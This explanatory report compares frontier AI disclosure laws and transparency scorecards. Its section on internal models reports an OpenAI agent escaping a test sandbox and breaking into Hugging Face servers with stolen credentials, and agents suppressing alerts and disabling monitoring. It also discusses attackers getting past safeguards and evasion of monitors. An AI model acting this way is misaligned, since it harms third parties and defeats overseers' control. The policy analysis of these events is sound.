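# Transparency, safety and intervention in AI policy: how each is measured and where they conflict

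## What do the three goals mean?

Frontier AI policy is the set of laws, agreements and company commitments that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. It has three goals. Transparency means the public and the state know what developers are doing. Safety means models meet a standard of acceptable risk. Intervention means a public authority can delay, restrict, withdraw or shut down a model, or require changes to it.

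Public debate often fails to distinguish the three goals. *Mapping AI Policy*, the Institute for Law & AI's primer for lawmakers, observes that the media use "AI legislation" to describe bills on deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI. Even among laws on frontier models, one may do a great deal for transparency and almost nothing for intervention.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. California's main frontier-model law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington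 think tank's comparison of nine regulatory schemes, explains that the EU sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models individually.

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and sell access. Customers send requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The developer can then watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts or switch the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, and the developer has no such control over the copies.

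A company can also use a model internally, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the term excludes this internal deployment, which the law covers through separate, more confidential rules.

Evaluations, safety frameworks and system cards recur in the laws. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For instance, testers might give the model a mock computer network and see whether it can break in. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts and what it does when they are reached. A system card is a document released with a particular model that reports its tests, risks and safeguards.

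### Rules that serve a goal and rules that only seem to

SB 53's transparency rules require useful information about danger only from large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. By the time they release a new frontier model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, through one of a few listed routes, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Smaller frontier developers only have to list seven items: a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output that the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, so their "transparency reports" can be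 complete without mentioning any tests.

A safety rule needs a standard that a model can fail. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, comes close to setting one. Under Commitment 4, signatories specify in advance which risks they will accept, and they use those criteria to decide whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model. Letting each developer choose its own level of acceptable risk is a weakness. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that a developer that has fixed its criteria beforehand cannot loosen them when a release is due.

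California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which turns a voluntary promise into one that the state can enforce. The law sets no safety threshold of its own, however, so a company with a lax threshold complies as fully as a company with a strict one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a "very light-touch approach" that "does not prescribe any particular standards".

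The clearest example of intervention is Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The current text (European Commission, *Article 93*) allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provision in a July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of that draft, calls this "a disclosure requirement only". A developer could have answered "no" and complied. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in the ability to shut down models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The enacted SB 53 contains neither requirement.

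### The 2023 building blocks

This division of the subject goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues that frontier models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. It concludes that regulation needs at least three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, visibility for regulators into what developers are doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance.

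Standards correspond to safety and visibility to transparency. Compliance is broader than intervention, which covers only the strictest compliance measures. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range that runs from voluntary certification, through public naming of offenders and fines, to loss of market access and a licence that a company must hold before it deploys or even develops a model. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that early rules could lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research and entrench large firms. Some of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, calls suspicion of industry bias "healthy".

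Each block is of little use without the others. If every developer published every test result, readers would know a great deal about each model but would have no agreed way to decide which results should have stopped a release. A standard would solve that problem, but someone would then have to check whether companies meet it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a regulator can easily see whether a company submitted a model for review but would struggle to see whether the company's internal practice matches its public commitments. Without audits, investigations or whistleblowers, the regulator has to rely on the developer's own claim that it meets the standard.

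Officials also need facts to use a power to stop models. "All administrative enforcement measures depend on adequate information," Anderljung and colleagues write, and an official who lacks it will either leave the power unused or guess. In turn, the threat of a penalty often produces the information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for general-purpose models, requests access to a model to evaluate it, the provider must comply or face fines.

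Of the three goals, transparency is the most established in law. California and New York enacted disclosure and incident-reporting duties in 2025, and Illinois followed on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois also requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

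Public standards are much less developed. The state laws rely on frameworks that developers write themselves, and the EU Code lets its signatories decide what level of risk is acceptable. The EU and the US differ sharply on compliance. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and model access, require risk mitigation, fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and request that a model be withdrawn. However, it describes technical dialogue with companies as its "first tool of choice". No US statute creates a comparable power over frontier models. Three federal bills would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) still described them as proposals on December 4, 2026.

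In CSIS's reading of this history, the most demanding state proposals failed and those that mirrored existing industry practice passed. Whether that is a fault depends on how much one thinks lawmakers can know at this stage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to begin with standards and visibility, but they expected that enforcement by a public authority would have to follow.

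### Three levels of measurement

An observer can measure progress toward any of the goals at three levels: whether a rule exists, whether the people it binds follow it, and whether it changes outcomes.

The existence of AI legislation is easy to establish but also easy to overrate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, but only a handful concern frontier models.

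Finding out whether companies follow a rule requires an agency with the legal authority, expertise and money to inspect them. The institute cites research on deterrence that found the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. If this holds for AI developers, a modest fine with regular audits should produce more compliance than a huge fine that nobody expects to pay. The institute argues that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it creates "the illusion of oversight" while harmful practices continue.

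Outcomes are the hardest to measure because catastrophes are rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that a law worked. Researchers look instead at more immediate signs, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in November 2025 that developers were layering several safeguards and that one common type of attack was succeeding less often. Sophisticated attackers still got past them about half the time when they had ten attempts.

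An attacker's chance of success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt were independent and succeeded 7 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn as they go. Even so, a developer could follow every rule on safeguards and truthfully report that its safeguards stop 93 percent of attacks, while an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of getting through.

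### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a large developer is three weeks from releasing a frontier model through its own servers. Its testers find that the model can coach a moderately skilled person through breaking into a hospital network, which no earlier model could do.

In California the company does not have to publish anything yet, because the duty to report begins with release. It also does not have to file an incident report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident covers actual injury or harm, and models that deceive their developer outside a test, but not a dangerous ability that testers find before it causes harm. If the company is already using the model internally, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months.

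Even these duties may not cover the finding. Under SB 53, expert-level help to a human counts as a route to catastrophic risk only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but in the invented case a human is at the keyboard. The July 2025 draft had covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text left out assistance. In June, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) described a US House bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities as such.

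California holds the company to the framework it wrote. If the company promised there to hold back a model with this ability until safeguards are in place, it must do so. But it may amend the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A signatory of the EU Code would have to compare the finding with criteria it had set earlier, and could release the model only if the risk was acceptable under them. Anderljung and colleagues would also ask how much the model raises the attacker's chances over what he could manage without it. Coaching that only repeats a public manual would raise those chances less than coaching that works where the manual fails.

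The company can act first, by delaying the release, strengthening the safeguards or limiting access to customers it has vetted. California's attorney general can sue if the company fails to follow its framework or makes a misleading statement, for a penalty of up to $1 million, but cannot order the company to wait. The Commission could evaluate the model, request mitigation if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, and, as a last resort, request that the company keep the model off the European market.

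The US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to examine models before release, according to CSIS, so its staff might discover the ability themselves. The agreements are voluntary. The federal government can also use older powers, as it did in June 2026 with an export control directive against two Anthropic models. Each of these authorities would have to learn of the finding while the weights were still on the company's servers, because an order to the developer cannot recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

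## What must AI developers disclose, and to whom?

Four laws govern most of what frontier developers must tell the public and the authorities. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already apply. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires developers to register starting the same day and to publish a safety framework starting a year later.

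### Four sets of duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) became the model for the other states. New York first passed a quite different act, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats most of California's definitions word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does the same in its engrossed text, the version that includes a chamber's amendments.

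The EU AI Act reaches further, covering every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. The Code of Practice details the extra duties for systemic-risk models, including deadlines for reporting serious incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) puts those deadlines at 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

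| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 |
| Who carries the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for systemic-risk models |
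| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report with each release | Same as California | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to manage risk |
| What only the authority gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months | Same as California, but the office must agree to any other schedule | Same as New York | Technical documentation on request; under the Code, the framework and model report |
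| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 2 to 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who handle the risk of safety incidents | No provision in the act | Same group as California | General EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover |

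The reporting periods differ in length and starting point. California counts 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois count 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A company still investigating could argue in California that it has not yet discovered an incident, which would be harder to argue in the other two states.

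The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that makes $500 million a year, the smallest that SB 53 treats as large. The EU maximum for the same company would be about $15 million. An earlier version of SB 53 set its maximum penalty at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the late amendments. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers.

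New York and Illinois require large developers to register, which California does not. From January 1, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts. Each state will publish a list of registered companies, showing outsiders which developers accept that the law covers them. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York had opened registration by mid-November and that the attorney general, Letitia James, was setting up a dedicated enforcement team. New York's office may also write rules requiring further reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports there, has no such general power, so stricter duties in California would need a new statute.

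All three states let developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of the published document cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary, but in Illinois the outside auditor can check, because the law gives the auditor every unredacted version.

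### The reasoning behind the state laws

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked the academic leaders Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice on governing frontier models. Their working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report endorses no particular bill, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found that SB 53 adopts key elements of it.

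Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so policy should draw on that expertise and begin by requiring them to publish information. The state should set clear standards for these disclosures, because the industry has not settled on norms. The report lists four areas where outsiders know too little: how companies acquire data, what safety and security practices they follow, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have once in use.

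Published information is still the developer's own account, so the report calls for independent ways to check safety claims. It cites consumer products and energy as industries where regulators combined company expertise with outside verification. It recommends protecting whistleblowers, who can reveal what a company left out, and giving legal protection, called a safe harbor, to outside researchers who test a model in good faith. It also recommends a system for reporting harm after release, because even perfect safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome. An agency that already oversees medical devices or banks may be able to deal with a harm in its own field once it learns of it, so harm reports need not go to a new AI regulator.

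SB 53 follows this advice unevenly. It covers safety practices, testing before release, incidents and whistleblowers. It requires no disclosure about data acquisition and little about effects after release, apart from the most serious incidents. It is weakest on verification. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties and how far they took part in its assessments, but it can comply by truthfully reporting that they took no part. The law also contains no safe harbor for evaluators. Much will depend on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on that question by Cuéllar and twelve others, predicts that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

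### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees who disclose information to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

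Employees who qualify have strong protection against retaliation. An employee who sues over a dismissal, for example, must show that the disclosure was probably one factor in it. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

However, SB 53 protects only the few employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on a product team who happens to find a hidden test result would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations of law. This leaves a gap, since a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how those amendments narrowed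 eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the bill had sought. Illinois copied SB 53's narrow definition of who is protected. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on other laws.

### Which information is useful to whom

Information that helps a regulator may mean nothing to a customer, and details that are safe to give an auditor may help a thief if the developer publishes them.

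Disclosing training data matters most to people with a stake in it, such as writers and artists who want to know whether a company used their work. Researchers can also use the disclosures to look for gaps and biases in the data. The EU requires a public summary of training data, and California requires documentation under a law separate from SB 53. Developers regard their choice of data as a competitive advantage. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI has sued to block the California law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

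The amount of computation is mainly useful to regulators, because it determines which models the laws cover. Disclosing the total reveals less about a company's methods than disclosing its data does, though competitors can infer the scale of its spending. SB 53 does not require developers to publish the total, so outsiders who suspect that a model has crossed the legal threshold have to estimate it. The law does require California's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether people outside a company can verify that the company is covered.

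Business customers need to know what a model can do and which uses its developer forbids. Even the short list of disclosures that SB 53 requires from every frontier developer can help a hospital choose software, and it costs the developer almost nothing. The documentation that the EU requires for companies that build on a model gives business customers more detail.

Test results are more useful, but they put a greater burden on the developer. Regulators and auditors can use them to judge whether a developer's risk assessment is sound, if they also know how it ran the tests. Experts outside government can compare the results with the developer's promises. The developer pays for the testing and risks a result that is embarrassing or shows rivals how far ahead it is. SB 53 only requires developers to publish summaries.

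Developers should disclose the details of their safeguards only to auditors and regulators, because a full description of a company's misuse filters would help attackers as well as auditors find holes in them. The public can get most of the benefit, at much less risk, from an outline of which protections exist and whether anyone independent has tried to break them.

Developers report incidents to the state first, in California through a Cal OES portal that the public can also use to file reports. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report candidly, because they fear lawsuits and bad press, but it also keeps other developers from learning of a failure they might share. To address this, California will publish an annual report of anonymized, combined figures starting in January 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. There are so few frontier developers that these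 reports may have to be vague to hide who had an incident. Regulators could at least share the details with one another. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as the secure channel.

Governance information covers who decides on a release, which rules bind them and how staff can object. Publishing it takes little extra work, because large developers have already written most of it down in their frameworks, and it lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group could make the accusation only because the commitments were public. However,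 a developer that expects outsiders to check every sentence also has a reason to promise less.

### Models used only inside a company

The state laws require public reports only when a model is released, so a company can use a model internally for months, including to write code and help train its successor, without publishing a report on it. A late amendment to SB 53 widened this gap by replacing public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries to the state.

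Some duties apply before release. In its published framework, the developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The duty to report critical safety incidents covers internal models too.

An incident in July 2026 showed how little that duty covers. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Most readers would call this a critical safety incident, but SB 53 defines the term more narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it reaches the law's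 catastrophic scale. Deceiving the developer outside a test counts only if the conduct also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the break-in and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the company's request that the state strengthen the law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He also cited OpenAI's report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The public learned of both events because OpenAI announced them.

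Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with a list of what developers should disclose about internal models. They count a model as internal if it carries out "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use the same model. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public chatbot that also helps to build its successor. They worry that a misaligned or compromised model doing these tasks could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains the next model.

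Charnock and colleagues' first category of disclosure is capabilities. Developers would explain how their internal models relate to the public ones, report scores on tests of AI research and software engineering, and say how much of their internal computing power they use to run the internal models. Outsiders could then spot sudden jumps and estimate how fast a company is automating its own research. The same facts might reveal a new training run to competitors, and news that one company had shifted computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication or releasing only rounded summaries, and giving regulators the exact figures. They concede that the best models may soon score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

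The usage items on the list cover which tasks the models perform, how long they work without human steering (seconds, hours or days), and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This information indicates how far an error could spread before anyone noticed. Disclosing it could also expose proprietary methods or draw criticism of a company that lets its models run unattended. According to the paper, confidentiality cannot remove the risk of criticism, since a regulator may dislike what it reads, but the company still gains by finding the problem early.

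For safety mitigations, developers would describe how they monitor internal models, whether they have tried to defeat that monitoring, and how the models score on tests for misaligned behavior. There is some evidence of a benefit. David Rein, of the independent evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. But describing the monitoring could help people, or the model itself, evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies publish how they train their models to behave well, which carries little of this risk, and share how specific monitors work only with trusted reviewers.

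Governance, the last category, covers forbidden uses, access, staff rules and the company's plans for responding to worrying behavior. Knowing who can use a powerful internal model helps outsiders judge the danger from insiders and the concentration of power. Anthropic disclosed that it stress-tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wide internal use, so outsiders can now debate whether 24 hours is enough. But a company that must publish what it finds may stop looking closely. It may also cite a competitor's weaker rules to defend its own.

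If a developer will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four items: the behaviors it watches for and how it plans to respond, the ways its internal models outperform its public ones, the safeguards in place, and the share of training changes that humans review. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The 90-day deadline is easy to enforce, but the requirement to report sooner is harder to enforce because the company alone decides whether a change is significant.

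The proposal's main weakness is verification. It acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because each report leaves a written record. That seems optimistic, since a record deters lying only if the truth can come out some other way, such as through a whistleblower or an inspection. METR's recent assessment supports the proposal better, because four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) opened their strongest internal models to an outside evaluator for it.

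Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a narrower duty to submit confidential quarterly filings on automated AI research. SB 53 already has a quarterly timetable, but it requires a summary only of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. A company can comply by reporting its conclusions without the facts behind them. Filings on automation itself could let officials track changes in, for example, the share of research that models carry out, and draw their own conclusions. The filings would not inform the public, and officials would need the expertise to interpret them.

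Under an earlier proposal, a developer would also tell the public that a model had reached a certain capability, without saying how. If the company in the invented case had to do this, hospitals would learn that a model could coach a moderately skilled person through breaking into their networks, and they could start strengthening their defenses before the model's release. The announcement would reveal no attack technique or training method, but competitors and attackers would learn that the capability is achievable, which may be the most useful information for some of them.

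## How is transparency measured?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to score transparency. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published it three times since October 2023. "Foundation model" is their term for a general-purpose model that other products build on. The term covers frontier models and much smaller ones, and some of the highest-scoring companies make the smaller kind.

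### How the index works

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what a developer has made public. Each "yes" earns one point, for a maximum score of 100. The researchers score each developer on one flagship model.

In the latest edition, 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computation and the people who labeled the data. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company handles misuse and complaints.

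*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took a year to produce. The researchers first revised the indicators and sent them to outside reviewers. They then asked 23 companies to write a report addressing all 100 indicators within four weeks, with up to two more weeks on request. Seven companies did so. For six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched websites, model documentation and regulatory filings themselves, with help from an AI agent. Public information can evidently be hard to find, since the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the team found material that the agent had missed on an average of 8.

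Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed 89 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and had a week to begin a response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. A company could point to evidence the researchers had overlooked or publish new information. These exchanges raised the average score by almost 10 points.

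### Three editions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten companies on transparency. The average was 37 out of 100, with Meta highest at 54 and Amazon lowest at 12. Companies disclosed least about their models' effects on society, where they earned 11 percent of the available points, and about data labor and computation, where they earned 17 percent each. None disclosed who created its training data or the data's copyright status.

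*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) covers 14 companies. The average score rose to 58 in May 2024, and the top score to 85. The companies earned 46 percent of the upstream points, 61 percent of the model points and 65 percent of the downstream points. Much of the improvement came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers relied on information that was already public, but in 2024 companies wrote their own reports, in which they disclosed new information for about 17 indicators on average.

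In December 2025 the average fell to 41. IBM scored 95, the highest total in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies earned 15 percent of the points for describing the properties of their training data, 25 percent for usage data and 26 percent for computation. This is the most recent edition, so no score yet reflects a full year of California's SB 53 or the EU's enforcement powers.

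The results on risk matter most for frontier policy. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not tell whether a model had solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

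### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is misleading

The two editions scored different companies on different questions, so the 17-point drop does not measure how much more secretive the industry became.

Four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. They averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down. Judging by the published scores, the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points. Of those nine, IBM gained 31 points and the business software company Writer gained 16, while the other seven all scored lower than before. Mistral lost 37 points, partly because its 2024 flagship was an open-weight model and its 2025 flagship was not.

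The indicators changed even more than the companies did. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones by rewording, splitting or merging them. They also made the criteria stricter. A company could previously earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but under the new criteria it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

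The researchers also gathered evidence differently. All nine returning companies had written their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. Across the whole 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, while the others scored 25. Part of that gap exists because a company can publish facts in its report that no outsider could have found. Another part is probably due to secretive companies declining to participate.

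Even so, transparency did decline. The best evidence is that some companies stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the size of its training data and the amount of computation used in training. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, although its Llama 2 report had set out which behaviors the model should avoid. Companies also became less willing to cooperate. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

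### Other scorecards

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* covers only what happens after a model's release. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 organizations. The report rates four practices across the field: sharing information on usage, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. It separates the leaders in each practice from everyone else but does not rank companies.

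The leaders made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three. The rest of the field made "limited" progress on incidents. Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. For instance, companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. The ratings are too coarse to track small changes, and the summary gives the rest of the field both "limited" and "moderate" for usage information.

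*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines a single type of document in much more depth. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria by importance and supported each of the 780 grades with quotations and reasons.

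Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the 12 would score 54 percent, three times the median. Most companies could thus improve a good deal by copying their competitors.

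The frameworks are weakest in the parts an outsider would need to hold a company to its commitments. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. Most companies say only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, so it would be hard to show that they had broken a commitment.

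The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety in general, with a separate grade for information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 and gave it to a panel of seven experts. Each panelist graded the areas in their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

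| Company | Transparency index, 2024 | Transparency index, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | B+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | B- |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | B- |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | D- |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | D |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | D- |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | D |

The two measures have the same top three companies but differ on most of the rest. DeepSeek scores more than twice as high as xAI on the transparency index but gets a lower grade from the Future of Life Institute. One reason is that the institute's ten indicators for information sharing cover more than disclosure. Two concern publishing the instructions and behavior rules given to a model, and another concerns reporting serious incidents. Others give companies credit for signing the EU Code of Practice and answering the institute's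 own survey. Companies also get credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which a company could oppose while being completely open about its models.

The scorecards are also less independent than they look. SaferAI's study and the Future of Life Institute's index both rank Anthropic first for its safety framework, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to assess the frameworks. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34 percent, and the institute's panel later gave it a B-. Anthropic revised its framework between the two assessments, but most of the difference probably comes from the choice of scale.

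### What a score leaves out

A transparency score counts statements, whether or not they are true. A developer that publishes a flattering but false test result earns the same point as one that publishes an accurate one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. Stelling and colleagues warn that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. They also note that they grade whether a commitment is present, not how good it is.

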